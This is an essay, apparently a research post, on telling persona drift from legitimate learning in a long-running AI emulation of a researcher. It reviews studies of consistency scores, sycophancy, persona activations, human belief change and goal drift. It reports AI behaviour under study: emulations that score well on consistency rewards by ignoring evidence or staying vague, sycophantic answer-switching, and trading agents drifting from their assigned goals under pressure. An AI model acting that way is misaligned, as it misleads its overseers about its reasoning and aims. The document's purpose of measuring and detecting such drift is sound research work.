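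The models' traits shifted about as often when human studies report no clear change as when they report one, so the amount a persona changed was a poor guide to whether it should have changed. This comparison suits personality because psychologists have measured how people respond to common life events. Nobody has similar measurements of how Kolb responds to failed experiments, so scoring her in light of her evidence requires another way to determine the expected change.

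### When the score becomes a reward

A consistency score does more harm when someone trains a model on it. Abdulhai and colleagues did this with a small model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They used reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to produce text that earns a high reward, with the prompt-to-line score as the reward. Training raised that score by 58.5% in open-ended conversation, 20.6% for simulated students and 37.6% for simulated patients in therapy.

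Suppose the laboratory trained its emulation of Kolb in the same way, with her opinion of the method in the description. Every line that repeats the opinion would score 1, and every line that reports a lower probability would score 0, whatever the experiments showed, so the training in effect rewards the emulation for not learning. The emulation can also earn the full reward by avoiding the subject or being vague, because such lines don't contradict the description. If it did this, its reports might stay the same while its choice of experiments changed, and the laboratory would lose the record it needs to tell drift from learning.

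Updating the description during the run would not solve the problem, because somebody has to decide what the new description should contain. If the emulation writes it, a drifted emulation will write its drift into the description and then score perfectly.

Abdulhai and colleagues acknowledge that their method "may in fact penalize justified shifts in tone or perspective", and they hope to allow for characters that develop. Their simulated patients, for example, should not recover within one conversation. But some patients do improve over months of good therapy, and a simulated patient who could never improve would be useless for finding out which therapy works.

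Nobody seems to have trained a research emulation on such a reward and then tested whether it still learns from evidence. The best indirect evidence comes from work on sycophancy, the tendency of language models to agree with a user who is wrong. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, asked models factual questions and added a claim that contradicted the model's answer. The claim came either from the user or from a source described as trustworthy, such as an expert or a textbook. In half the questions, the model's first answer was wrong and the claim was right, so the model should have changed its answer.

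A consistency score would show only that Claude Opus 5 changed its answers less than Claude Sonnet 5. Opus 5 adopted the user's answer 21% of the time, compared with 78% for Sonnet 5, so it looks much more robust. But it also adopted the trustworthy source's answer only 27% of the time, compared with 98% for Sonnet 5.

This comparison could just mean that some models hold their first answers more firmly than others. Shapira and colleagues therefore tried to make individual models less sycophantic, using instructions that mentioned only the user. The models also became less willing to follow trustworthy sources, and the two effects had a correlation of 0.87 among the frontier models. When the team removed a small set of weights that supported sycophancy in open models, those models also became worse at accepting corrections from reliable sources. These were short factual tests, and none of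 the methods was a consistency reward. But the results suggest that resistance to bad influence and openness to good evidence depend partly on the same mechanisms, so discouraging one kind of change may also discourage the other.

The damage is probably avoidable. *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion* (2024) found that models trained only to resist persuasion became worse at accepting correct answers, and models trained only to accept it became worse at resisting misinformation. Training on a mixture improved both abilities. This training requires examples where someone knows whether the model should give way, and factual questions provide plenty. For Kolb, the laboratory would need cases where it knows how she responded to new evidence, and she may have left only a few.

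### Where consistency scores are useful

These scores were designed for a different purpose, which they serve fairly well. Luo and Laban wanted realistic conversations to use as training data. Their test conversations stop at 20 utterances, and they justify their measure by assuming that the questions concern stable attributes that don't depend on the topic. A person's values and ways of coping with stress rarely change during a short chat, so a large change in the answers is probably a fault.

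The faults they were trying to prevent are also real. One is echoing, in which a model abandons its role and starts talking like its partner. When the models saw the conversation history in the usual format, human annotators found echoing in 9% to 82% of the conversations they checked, depending on the pair of models. When Luo and Laban relabelled the history so that each model could tell its own lines from its partner's, the annotators found none, and the drift score fell too.

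Abdulhai and colleagues give examples that are clearly drift rather than learning. A model playing Ethan, who grew up in Wisconsin and works for a brewery, says that he comes from the Pacific Northwest and works in search and rescue. Another, playing Deborah from West Virginia, copies her conversation partner's remarks about the parks of Duluth. A simulated patient with depression becomes cheerful after a few turns. Nothing in the conversation could justify these changes, and a consistency score rightly penalizes them.

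The three-copy example shows the limits of this defence. If a copy starts where the original started, the distance it has moved differs from its real error by at most the distance the original would have moved. The score is therefore within 0.02 of the real error on a question where Kolb would have shifted by 0.02, but it could be off by as much as 0.40 where she would have shifted by 0.40.

The laboratory can therefore use consistency scores on matters that the evidence should not affect, such as where Kolb studied, which papers she has written and what she believed before the run began. If the emulation now thinks her method will fail, it should still report that in month one she gave it a 0.80 probability of success. Dated questions like this let the emulation change its mind without failing the test. A good score is only weak evidence that its current judgement is sound, because an emulation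 can remember Kolb's biography perfectly while its opinions drift.

For opinions, the laboratory could also treat a fall in the score as a reason to investigate, without assuming that something has gone wrong. This is sensible and takes little effort, but it would never flag the frozen copy, which had the largest error of the three. The laboratory would therefore also have to investigate an emulation whose opinions had stayed the same through six months of bad results.

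## What to record: beliefs, methods, style and aims

The laboratory has to collect most of the evidence before or during the run. If it waits until month six to ask whether Kolb would have changed her mind, it will have a new probability and some bland reports, but no way to reconstruct how the emulation arrived at them.

### The preparations, in order

Before the first day of work, the laboratory should save a *snapshot*, a complete state of the emulation that it can run again later. It should save more at regular intervals, perhaps every week. A snapshot contains the model's weights or exact version, the instruction that describes Kolb, the emulation's notes and files, and settings such as how randomly the model chooses its words. If an outside company runs the model, it may withdraw that version during the run, which would make the snapshots useless. A model whose weights the laboratory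 holds is therefore safer for a run of many months.

The next step is to write down 50 to 200 claims on which Kolb has a view, and to ask both Kolb and the emulation for a probability for each. The gap between their answers is the emulation's initial error. The claims need precise wording, because one such as "This method will detect deception in models" could come to mean something different after six months. A better version specifies the models, the share of deceptive answers the method must catch, the rate of false alarms allowed and a date. Some claims should be unrelated to the project, because a change there is suspicious. Others should be ones on which the default persona disagrees with Kolb, because they show whether the emulation is moving towards that persona. The laboratory can find these by putting the whole list to the underlying model with no persona. With fewer than 50 claims,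 a few odd answers could dominate the result. Answering 200 would take Kolb nearly seven hours at two minutes each.

Kolb should then state in advance what would change her mind about each claim, in which direction and by roughly how much. She might write that if the method missed planted deception in four models out of five, her confidence would fall from 0.80 to about 0.55. If she has little time, she can do this for only the 30 most important claims. Her statements are only a guide, because she will not foresee every result and may be wrong about how she would react. The laboratory should keep them out of the emulation's input, because the emulation could otherwise follow them without reasoning as she would.

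Once the run starts, the laboratory should keep a dated log of the papers, raw results and arguments that reach the emulation. This log becomes the evidence package, so the emulation's own commentary belongs in a separate file. Another file should list things that might influence the emulation without being evidence, such as a change to its instructions or repeated messages urging one conclusion. The log should also record who chose each paper and experiment, so that the laboratory can check the emulation's choice of evidence separately.

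To find out what the emulation currently thinks, the laboratory should copy its state, question the copy and then delete it, so that the questions never enter the history of the emulation that does the research. Questions can change a run. An emulation that must give a probability for Kolb's method every week may start defending its earlier figure, or may put more work into the claims that the laboratory keeps asking about.

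The laboratory should ask the copy each question several times, always from the same state, to measure how much its answers vary by chance. If 20 answers about a claim have a standard deviation of 0.06, their average has a standard error of 0.06/√20, or about 0.013. A change of 0.10 in the average between two checks would then be far larger than the noise. Repeated questions measure only the noise within one run, so the laboratory also has to start several runs from the same snapshot, side by side, to measure the variation between them.

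Researchers have tried several of these steps in short experiments. Luz de Araujo and colleagues repeated the same questions during each dialogue, while Luo and Laban asked theirs outside it. In *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues tested whether AI agents that trade simulated stocks keep to the goal they are given. They repeated each experiment with 20 random seeds (numbers that fix the chance events in a run), compared it with a baseline run, and asked the agent about its goal only at the end. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) saved one agent's history and let other models continue from it. Some parts of the procedure are proposals: the list of claims with Kolb's own probabilities, the conditions she sets in advance, the separation of evidence from commentary, and the use of the whole procedure over months.

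### Six kinds of change

A single measure of change would mix things that should stay the same with things that should change, so it is better to sort the records into six kinds.

| What changes | How much to expect | A legitimate cause | What drift looks like |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biography | None, apart from additions | A new event, or the correction of an error in the starting description | The emulation loses or invents details of Kolb's past |
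| Factual beliefs | Anything from none to a lot, depending on the evidence for each claim | A relevant entry in the evidence log | A belief moves with no relevant entry, or towards the default persona's answer whatever the results |
| Methods | Some | The old method failed, or a better tool appeared | The emulation switches to the most common design in the literature although hers was working |
| Writing style | Little within six months, for the same kind of document | A new genre, audience or co-author | Every kind of document moves towards the model's own prose |
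| Standards of evidence | Little | The old standard let a serious error through | The emulation accepts studies of a kind it rejected in month one |
| Aims | Very little | Kolb sought out a new concern and had reasons to take it up | The emulation adopts an aim that its surroundings keep pressing on it, or treats a means as the end |

The expected amounts are rough judgements, and studying how real scientists have revised their views can improve them. A change in one row may also cause a change in another. For example, if the simulated Kolb loses confidence in her method, she has a good reason to try a different one.

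To track methods, the laboratory can give a side copy the same small research problem at every check and ask it for a plan. The simulated Kolb's new experimental method looks like learning if the log records that her usual one had just produced results nobody could interpret. It looks like drift if nothing had gone wrong and the new method is the one the underlying model gives when it has no persona.

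Standards of evidence are especially important to record because they affect every factual belief. An emulation that has begun to accept weak studies will have a paper in the log to justify each new opinion, so its beliefs will seem to follow the evidence. One way to catch this is to write ten short invented studies, some with a planted flaw such as a missing control group, and ask a side copy at every check how much each one should change Kolb's mind. Because the studies stay the same, different answers suggest that the standards have changed. Some of the studies should come from a field the emulation doesn't work on during the run, because in its own field it may have learned that a certain kind of experiment often misleads, and Kolb would then discount such experiments too.

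### Writing style

Real authors' styles change over time. *Consistent yet Contextual* (2026) tested how well a model of an author's style from one period could identify the same author's texts from another. The model did best within a period and worse as the periods grew further apart. Texts from any one period were still easy to identify, so the authors had moved to a different style of equal complexity rather than become erratic. *The Evolution of the Idiolect over the Lifetime* examined 11 nineteenth-century French novelists and found that, for ten of them, the differences between their books followed the order of writing more closely than chance would produce.

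The direction of change is harder to predict. Pennebaker and Stone analysed ten well-known authors from the past 500 years, according to The New Republic's *Facebook Study*. Six used words such as "I" relatively less as they aged, while Shakespeare used them more. Some apparent effects of age may be changes in the language as a whole. Goldfield and Hoover warn in *Homebodies and Gad-Abouts* that results for individual authors have varied so much that it is unwise to generalise. Most of this work covers literary careers that lasted decades, so a large change in Kolb's style within six months would be surprising.

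A change of genre can quickly change a writer's style. *Authorship identification under domain shift* (2023) recommends comparing writers within one register (the kind of language suited to a situation) and following the same writers across registers to see which differences persist. The laboratory should therefore compare papers with papers and informal notes with notes. There is less evidence on co-authors, but the same survey points out that editing by another person or a language model changes what an analyst can learn from a text, and that light correction and extensive rewriting have different effects. If a colleague or a second model rewrites the emulation's reports, the laboratory should keep the drafts.

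Style drift probably has a recognisable direction, towards the underlying model's own style. *Beyond "AI Language"* (2026) argues that each language model has an *idiolect*, its own distinct version of the language. According to the paper, this idiolect appears unprompted, and prompting cannot remove it from the default version of the model. The laboratory can therefore compare the emulation's prose both with Kolb's writing and with text that the underlying model writes with no persona. Prose that moves away from Kolb but no closer to the model may have some other cause, such as a new audience. The comparison may not require long texts, since *Idiosyncratic but not Arbitrary* (2021) found individual style to be consistent in social media texts of only 100 tokens (roughly 75 English words). Technical reports probably leave less room for individual habits, so they may require longer samples.

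In *Point of Order*, Merrill and Srivastava (2025) measured something similar over long simulated meetings. They used public recordings of appeal hearings in Washington, DC, a school board in Virginia and a district council in New Zealand to build emulations of the speakers, some with prompts and others with fine-tuning. A classifier trained on the real transcripts then predicted the speaker of each simulated turn. *Speaker attribution accuracy* is the share of turns that it assigned to the intended person.

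Merrill and Srivastava calculated this accuracy for the first and last 10% of each simulation. The average absolute change was 0.128 with prompting and 0.080 with fine-tuning, and the fine-tuned emulations changed less in 12 of 18 matched comparisons. These averages don't show whether accuracy rose or fell. In the court hearings, accuracy for one prompted model fell by 0.38 in one version of the test and 0.45 in another. The fine-tuned emulations often became easier to recognise as the meeting went on, probably because the fine-tuning examples included earlier dialogue, which a simulated meeting lacks at the start. The absolute measure counts this improvement as drift too.

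Accuracy was also low overall. With the full prompt, the classifier assigned fewer than half of the fine-tuned emulations' turns to the right person, so an emulation's score may be stable even though it was never very recognisable. To apply the measure to Kolb, the laboratory could train a classifier on her writing, writing by colleagues who work on the same subject, and text from the default persona. Including the colleagues' writing makes it harder for the classifier to recognise her by topic alone.

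### Measuring the persona inside the model

A laboratory that has the model's weights can also examine its *activations*, the numbers the model computes internally as it processes text. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) used activations to measure how close a model is to its default persona.

They collected prompts for 275 roles, such as editor and jester, and 240 questions that different characters would answer differently. Three open models (Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B) each gave 1,200 answers per role, and a judge model filtered out answers that did not play the role. For each role, the team averaged the activations over the remaining answers to get a vector. They did the same for answers that the model gave as its ordinary self. The Assistant Axis is the difference

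a = m₀ − (1/R) Σᵣ mᵣ,

where m₀ is the average for the default persona, mᵣ is the vector for role r, and R is the number of roles that the model fully played. If a new answer has the average activation h, its position on the axis is

p = ⟨h, a⟩ / ‖a‖,

the length of h in the direction of a. A higher value means that the answer is closer to the default persona.

The axis also affects behaviour. When Lu and colleagues pushed the activations away from its default end, the models became more likely to take on other identities. Qwen, for instance, gave itself a birthplace and years of work experience.

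The team then gave the models no role and followed them through simulated conversations of up to 15 turns. The models stayed close to the default persona while they helped with code or writing, but moved away from it in conversations that resembled therapy and in philosophical discussions about AI. The user's latest message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in how close the next answer was to the default persona.

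Lu and colleagues use "persona drift" for movement away from the default persona, whereas an emulation risks moving towards it. Their results are discouraging for simulated researchers because technical questions and well-defined tasks, which make up nearly all of the simulated Kolb's work, kept the models near the default. In one example, a prompt made Qwen play a broker who helps with insider trading. Requests for explanations and practical advice gradually brought it back into the default range, where it refused the next harmful request in half of the runs. The paper's remedy for drift is to stop activations from falling below a typical default level on the axis, which would push an emulation towards the default persona.

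A rise on the axis means the emulation has moved closer to the default persona, but not necessarily that it has become less like Kolb. Very different characters can lie about equally far from the default, as the roles of angel and demon do. The role of researcher lies close to the default, so a faithful emulation of Kolb may have nearly the same position as one that has drifted.

Suppose activations had only two dimensions, with the axis as the first and bluntness as the second. The default persona is at (10, 0) and Kolb is at (8, 3). An emulation at (8, −3) has the same position on the axis as Kolb but is 6 units away from her. Another at (9, 3) has moved towards the default but is 1 unit away from Kolb.

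It would be more suitable to average the activations of the first-day snapshot to get a vector for Kolb, then track how far later activations move from it. Like a consistency score, this measure suits only questions that the new evidence should not affect. The vector also may not capture an individual. Lu and colleagues studied broad types of character and used no frontier models.

### Aims

Kolb's aims are what she is trying to achieve, such as finding out whether people can catch a model deceiving them. The stock-trading experiments show how an agent's pursuit of an aim can change over a long task.

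Arike and colleagues told four models from 2024 to manage a fund. Each agent's goal was either to maximise profit or to minimise carbon emissions, and every stock served one of these at the expense of the other. Over 30 trading quarters the agents received emails and news articles that favoured the opposite goal but never told them to change. The drift score compares this run with a baseline run that had no such pressure:

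drift = φ_b − φ_e.

φ is the share of available money that the agent invested in line with its goal, measured in the baseline run (b) and under pressure (e). Negative differences count as 0. An agent that invested 80% in line with its goal in the baseline run and 60% under pressure scores 0.20.

When the prompt simply stated the goal, the profit-seeking agents scored between 0.51 and 0.93 and the emissions-cutting agents between 0.25 and 0.37. Drift fell significantly when the prompt described the goal as the agent's only one and told it to ignore the other goal.

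In a second experiment, the agents first pursued profit as a means of cutting emissions later, then had to return to the emissions goal. Longer first phases generally led to more drift. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best and never bought the wrong stocks in 240 runs. But after 64 quarters of seeking profit, and under pressure from emails and news to continue, it scored 0.72 on a separate measure of failing to sell the stocks it already held. The agents' accounts of their goals largely matched what they did.

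Arike and colleagues also looked for the cause of the drift. Drift was mostly much lower when they replaced the first phase with filler text of the same length, so length alone did not explain it. A longer first phase no longer led to more drift when they cleared the agent's context but kept its holdings. The agents seem to have copied the pattern of their earlier actions, though some of the evidence for this is only suggestive.

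Newer models resist pressure better but can continue drift that an older model began. Menon and colleagues ran the same simulation with models from 2025 and found almost no drift over 30 quarters of pressure. They then had each model take over from GPT-4o mini, an older model that had drifted. Several continued in the wrong direction, and results varied widely between runs. Only GPT-5.1 recovered consistently across the tests. Some of the apparent drift came from unclear instructions. GPT-5-mini kept to its goal consistently once the prompt specified that the budget included stocks the fund already held.

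If the laboratory moves the simulated Kolb to a newer model halfway through and gives it the old notes, the new model may continue the old one's drift. Months of routine work carry a similar risk. The emulation might spend the spring raising a benchmark score to find out whether the method detects deception, and still be raising it in the autumn, when the score is no longer evidence about deception. The laboratory should write down Kolb's aims in order of priority and record which aim each task serves.

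The fund managers had a fixed goal and no good reason to abandon it, so every departure counted as an error. Kolb might have good reasons to change her aims. Nora Ammann, who writes on AI alignment, proposes judging a change of values by how it came about rather than by whether the new values are good. In her examples, three people come to love jazz. Daniel suspects that he is missing something and listens attentively for weeks until he appreciates it. Elsa joins a cult that uses coercive persuasion and drugs to make its members love jazz. Finley starts with no view of jazz and becomes obsessed because a recommendation algorithm keeps supplying videos about it.

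Ammann considers Elsa's change illegitimate but Daniel's legitimate, because he chose the process and could have slowed, stopped or redirected it. Finley's case has features of both. A commenter objects that some acceptable changes allow no way back, like crossing a hanging bridge where stopping halfway is dangerous. A person might endorse such a change both beforehand and later, when better informed. Ammann sees the appeal of this but doubts that anyone can know in practice what a better-informed self would accept. She offers her own account as a starting point.

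Daniel's suspicion came before his change, and the laboratory can check its records for a similar sequence. Suppose the emulation wrote in month two that preventing deception might matter more than detecting it, looked for work on prevention, and changed its priorities in month five. That looks more legitimate than the same change after weeks of messages from a manager who prefers prevention. But a legitimate change may still be unfaithful, because the emulation may have pursued an interest that Kolb would never have had. If the default persona had already taken over by month two, the early note would reflect only that persona's interests.

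A change of aims is harder to judge than a change of belief, even with complete records, because evidence alone cannot settle it. The essay *choosing for changing selves i* describes someone deciding whether to become a parent, who expects that having a child will change her values. She could decide by her current values or her later ones, which may give different answers. Similarly, Kolb would judge the emulation's new aim by her old aims, while the emulation would judge it by its new ones. Kolb can also say in advance which result would lower a probability, but she will find it much harder to say what would make her value something she does not yet appreciate.

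The laboratory also has to infer aims from choices that a change of belief might explain equally well. If the emulation abandons work on detection, it may have stopped caring about detection or only concluded that the method is hopeless. The laboratory can ask a side copy what it would work on if the method were certain to succeed. If the copy would return to the method, the emulation's beliefs have probably changed but not its aims. If the copy would still choose something else, the aims have probably changed as well.

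## How much real researchers change their minds

The simulated Kolb's confidence in her method fell from 0.80 to 0.35 in six months. To judge whether that is a large change, the laboratory needs to know how much real researchers change their minds when they see evidence against their beliefs. Few studies have measured this directly. More research covers how scientists change topics and how whole fields change, but it is weaker evidence about what any one person believes.

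### Beliefs about a particular finding

In *Psychologists Substantially (but Insufficiently) Update Their Beliefs after Replication Evidence* (McDiarmid, 2021), each participant read summaries of three published findings in social psychology and estimated the size of each effect and the probability that it was more than trivial. Between 12 and 18 months later, they read the results of large replications by other laboratories and answered again. The analysis covers 1,096 psychologists.

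McDiarmid then calculated where each person would have ended by following Bayes' rule. He treated the person's first answers as a normal distribution of possible effect sizes, with mean m₀ and standard deviation s₀. The replication gave a second distribution, with mean m₁ and standard error s₁. The combined estimate weights each mean by its precision:

m = (m₀/s₀² + m₁/s₁²) / (1/s₀² + 1/s₁²).

In his example, a psychologist expects an effect of 0.25 and is 85% sure that it exceeds 0.10, the threshold for a trivial effect. This implies that her prior has a standard deviation of about 0.145. The replication finds an effect of 0.05 with a standard error of 0.05, which makes it far more precise than her prior. Combining the two gives an estimate of about 0.07, and her confidence that the effect exceeds 0.10 should fall from 85% to 27%.

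Some randomly chosen participants had also predicted how they would respond to six possible results. The table gives average confidence, in per cent, that an effect was more than trivial.

| What the replication implied | Before | Predicted | After | Bayes' rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower confidence | 63 | 31 | 28 | 5 |
| Higher confidence | 68 | 70 | 80 | 97 |

The psychologists changed their confidence a lot, but only about three-fifths as much as Bayes' rule implied after a failed replication and two-fifths as much after a successful one. That calculation assumes they trusted the replication, and some had doubts. But even in cases where the participant gave the replication the best possible ratings, McDiarmid found that confidence ended at 17% where Bayes' rule implied 4%, and at 83% where it implied 98%.

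Attachment to a finding explained little of this. People who wanted a finding to hold up lowered their confidence more than others did. But among people who began equally confident, each step up a five-point scale of attachment went with final confidence only about 2 percentage points higher.

If Kolb resembles these psychologists, a faithful emulation of her should also underreact. Suppose the six months of evidence justify a fall from 0.80 to 0.38. Someone who moves three-fifths of the way will stop at about 0.55. An emulation that ends at 0.35 will then be within 0.03 of what the evidence supports, but 0.20 away from Kolb.

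The predictions are encouraging for a laboratory that asks Kolb in advance what would change her mind. On average, the psychologists predicted their response to bad news to within about 3 points. They were worse at predicting their response to good news, expecting to gain about 2 points but gaining 12. UC Merced's *Prof. Paul Smaldino Studies Change in Psychologists' Beliefs in New Study* (2021), which describes the published version of the research, reports that they predicted their changes accurately. But averages can hide large individual errors, so Kolb's own predictions may be less reliable.

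There are two reasons for caution about the size of the changes. Every participant read replication results before answering again, so the study can't show how much answers drift in a year without new evidence. Participants' final confidence after bad news also varied widely, with a standard deviation of 25 points, though some of that reflects differences between the findings. If the emulation had seen evidence as strong as a large failed replication, a fall of 45 points would be larger than the average of 35 but not extraordinary.

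How much researchers change their minds also depends on the kind of evidence. In *How do psychology researchers interpret the results of multiple replication studies?*, Van den Akker, Wicherts and colleagues (2023) gave researchers descriptions of four experiments that tested the same theory. The researchers believed the theory more when more of the results were significant, and a direct replication affected their belief more than a conceptual one, which tests the same idea in a different way. The laboratory should therefore not expect every failed experiment to change Kolb's views by the same amount.

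### A team that gave up its main method

Google DeepMind's interpretability team changed its mind on a subject close to Kolb's, and the change is unusually well documented. In 2024 the team was a leading developer of *sparse autoencoders*, small networks that re-express a model's activations as a combination of a few "latents" chosen from many thousands. Developers hoped each latent would stand for one concept that people can understand. The team published improved designs and released Gemma Scope, a free collection of more than 400 sparse autoencoders for Google's Gemma 2 models.

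In March 2025, about eight months after that release, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues announced in *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks* that the team was making basic research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority. They had tested the method on the practical problem of detecting harmful intent in users' requests, including requests unlike the training data. If the latents matched the model's real concepts, a detector built from a few of them should have worked well on unfamiliar requests. The team compared this detector with a *linear probe*, a much simpler detector that takes a weighted sum of the activations.

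The linear probe was nearly perfect, even on unfamiliar requests. A detector that used a single latent could not fit the training data. With about 20 latents it could, but it did clearly worse than the probe on unfamiliar requests. The team then trained sparse autoencoders on chat data to suit them to the task, but this closed only about half the gap. Linear probes also did worse when they used the autoencoder's reconstruction of the activations, which suggested that the autoencoder was discarding useful information.

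Smith and colleagues cited these results and similar work by others as their reasons. They kept sparse autoencoders as one tool among several, but no longer expected them to transform the field, which they suspected had invested too much in them.

The team also changed how it chose methods. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published in December 2025, described a move away from trying to reverse-engineer models completely. The team now preferred to start from a concrete problem, measure progress on a proxy task, and try simple methods before complicated ones.

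By March 2025, the team had made a large but partial change in its view of sparse autoencoders, for reasons it could state and that came from its own experiments. Suppose someone had built an emulation of the team from its writing up to August 2024, then given it the same experimental results. A faithful emulation would have changed its view to a similar degree. One that still ranked sparse autoencoders first would have had an excellent consistency score but been unfaithful, and one that dismissed the method altogether would have gone too far.

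The case is well known because the change was large and public, so it cannot show how often such changes happen. The team also published no probabilities from before and after the change, and its members may have changed their minds by different amounts.

### Changes without good evidence

People also change their minds when they have learned nothing relevant. Albertazzi, Pin and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Fooling Yourself*, with 379 participants in a university laboratory. Some read about a series of thefts in a small town and judged which of two suspects was guilty. They gave a probability at the start and after each of ten clues, and earned more money for more accurate answers.

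The participants knew that each round had a 45% chance of a clue against the guilty suspect, a 30% chance of a clue against the innocent one, and a 25% chance of a clue that mentioned neither. A clue against one suspect is 1.5 times as likely if he is guilty as if he is innocent, so it should raise a belief in his guilt from 0.50 to 0.60. A clue that mentions neither is equally likely whoever is guilty, so it should not change that belief.

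A second group read the same story but, in place of each irrelevant clue, saw a message that there was no new information. A third group solved the same problem with coloured balls from two urns, where a white ball was the irrelevant clue.

| After an irrelevant clue | Theft story | Story with "no information" message | Urns |
|---|---|---|---|
| How often people changed their answer | 76.3% | 61.7% | 63.6% |
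| Average size of change | 0.142 | 0.051 | 0.103 |
| Share of people who tended to return towards 0.5 | 45.3% | 10.7% | 30.9% |

Irrelevant clues in the story tended to pull people's beliefs back towards 0.5, even when earlier clues had made one suspect much more likely. This could delay decisions. In a simulation based on these results, people needed a median of 41 clues to become 90% sure in the story condition, compared with 29 when a message replaced the irrelevant clues.

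Kolb might also lose confidence without good reason when she reads papers full of details irrelevant to her method. If so, a faithful emulation has to reproduce some of that loss, as it does her other mistakes.

This makes drift harder to recognise, because the default persona tends to hedge, so drift towards it can also pull strong beliefs back towards the middle. The laboratory should not excuse such a fall just because many people make the same error. In the theft story, 47.7% of participants belonged to a group that did not change its beliefs after irrelevant clues, and Kolb may resemble them. The laboratory could find out by giving her a short version of the task, with invented experiments in place of thefts. The sizes in the table are a poor guide to how far her beliefs would move, because the participants were not scientists judging their own subject and the ten rounds took minutes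 rather than months.

### Topics of research

Scientists' choice of topics is easier to study than their beliefs, because their publications record it. Jia, Wang and Szymanski (*Quantifying patterns of research interest evolution*, 2017) examined 14,715 physicists who had published at least 16 papers in the journals of the American Physical Society between 1976 and 2009. They used the journals' subject codes to turn each physicist's first eight papers into a vector of weights on 67 topics, and the last eight into another. The change in interests, J, is 1 minus the cosine between the two vectors, as in Luo and Laban's drift score. J is 0 if the physicist worked on the same topics in the same proportions both times, and 1 if the topics don't overlap. A physicist whose early papers were split equally between topics A and B, and whose later papers were split equally between B and C, would score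 0.5.

Most physicists' interests had changed little, and the share of physicists fell exponentially as J, the measure of change, increased. Complete changes happened but were very rare. When physicists took up a new subject, it was usually related to the old one, and they were more likely to return to a subject they had studied recently than to one from long ago. When Jia and colleagues shuffled the order of each person's papers, large changes became much rarer. This suggests that researchers tend to develop new interests over time rather than just alternate between a fixed set.

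The laboratory should be suspicious if the simulated Kolb leaves interpretability for an unrelated field within six months. A move to a neighbouring subject is much less surprising. But the 67 topics are too broad to detect a change of method within one subject, and a physicist who reversed her opinion of a theory while continuing to study it would score 0. The study also excludes people who published too little in these journals, many of whom may have left physics, so it may underestimate large changes.

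One reason researchers stay near their old topics is that they tend to be penalized for leaving. In *The Pivot Penalty in Research*, Hill, Yin and colleagues (2025) found that the further researchers move from their earlier work, the less impact their new work has. According to Nature Asia, the analysis covered 25.8 million papers and 1.7 million US patents. Papers that were further from a researcher's earlier work tended to be harder to publish, were cited less and were less likely to be among the most cited 5%. Research on COVID-19 generally had a high impact because people urgently needed it, but it too had less impact when the researchers had moved further from their earlier work.

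*The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots* (2026) found that the penalty for changing discipline begins as early as admission to doctoral programmes. Applicants who changed discipline and enrolled were also less likely to graduate, and no more likely to produce exceptional work. A recommendation from someone who had published in the new discipline seemed to remove about three-quarters of the admissions penalty.

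Kolb has practical reasons to stay in her field, because leaving could hurt her career or lose her a grant. The emulation has no career or grants to lose, so it may follow an interesting result into a new field that she would have admired without entering. Its opinion of the result could then match hers even though its choice of work did not.

### When a field changes but its members do not

The physicist Max Planck claimed that a new scientific truth wins because its opponents eventually die. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) tested a version of this claim in the life sciences. It compared the subfields of 452 eminent scientists who died while still active with similar subfields whose eminent scientists had survived.

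After a star researcher died, papers in the subfield by the star's former collaborators fell by 20.7%, relative to the comparison group. Papers by everyone else rose by 8.6%. Most of that growth came from newcomers to the subfield, whose papers relied less on the star's work and were disproportionately likely to become highly cited.

Azoulay and colleagues counted papers and grants rather than beliefs, so their results don't show whether established scientists refuse to change their minds. The collaborators may have published less because they had lost a partner. The new arrivals may have held the same views all along and stayed away because they did not want to challenge a leading figure. Few of the stars could have kept them out directly, since in the five years before their deaths only three sat on the panels that assess grant applications to the US National Institutes of Health, and only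 three edited journals. Azoulay and colleagues point out that earlier studies found little support for the idea that established scientists are slower than newcomers to accept revolutionary theories.

The study is mainly a reason for the laboratory not to infer Kolb's views from those of her field. If most interpretability papers start to criticize her method, that may be because new authors are writing them, not because researchers have changed their minds. An emulation of Kolb that follows the majority could therefore become less like her, even though the field's overall view really has changed.

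### General attitudes

Lasting change seems less common in general attitudes than in beliefs about particular findings. *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data* (Kiley and Vaisey, 2020) analysed 183 questions about attitudes and behaviour from the US General Social Survey, which interviewed the same people three times at two-year intervals.

With three interviews, we can tell a lasting change from a temporary one. Suppose someone rates her agreement with a statement at 2 in the first interview and 6 in the second. If she has changed her mind, her third answer should be close to 6. If her answers only vary around a settled attitude, the first two are equally good guides to it, so the third should on average be close to 4.

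The results were mixed but fitted settled attitudes better than lasting change. Most changes looked like short-term movement or measurement error, similar to the differences in people's answers to the social survey after only two weeks. Lasting changes were somewhat more common among younger people and on questions about public behaviour or prominent issues.

The respondents were members of the public, and nobody gave them new evidence between interviews, so the study does not show that Kolb would hold to her view after a failed experiment. It is more relevant to her broad outlook, such as her attitude to risk or her view of what science is for. A lasting change in that outlook within six months would be unusual, and the laboratory should look for a specific cause.

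### Typical amounts of change

These figures can help the laboratory to recognise an unusual change, but an unusual change may still be one that Kolb would have made.

| Kind of change | Typical size | Time span | Confidence in the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief in a finding after a replication that counts against it | Down 35 percentage points, about three-fifths of what Bayes' rule implies | 12 to 18 months between answers | Fairly high for the average psychologist, low for one person or another field |
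| Belief in a finding after a replication that supports it | Up 12 points, about two-fifths of what Bayes' rule implies | 12 to 18 months between answers | The same |
| Belief after an irrelevant detail in a story | 14 points on average, often towards 50% | Minutes | High for the experiment, low for scientists at work |
| Priority of a research method after it fails practical tests | From a main line of research to one tool among several | About 8 months | Low, because it comes from one well-known case |
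| Research topics | Little for most people, with complete changes very rare | First to last papers of a career | High for physicists as a group, low for any six-month period |
| General attitudes | Little lasting change on most questions | 4 years | Fairly high for the public, low for scientists |

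## Replaying the evidence to a fresh copy

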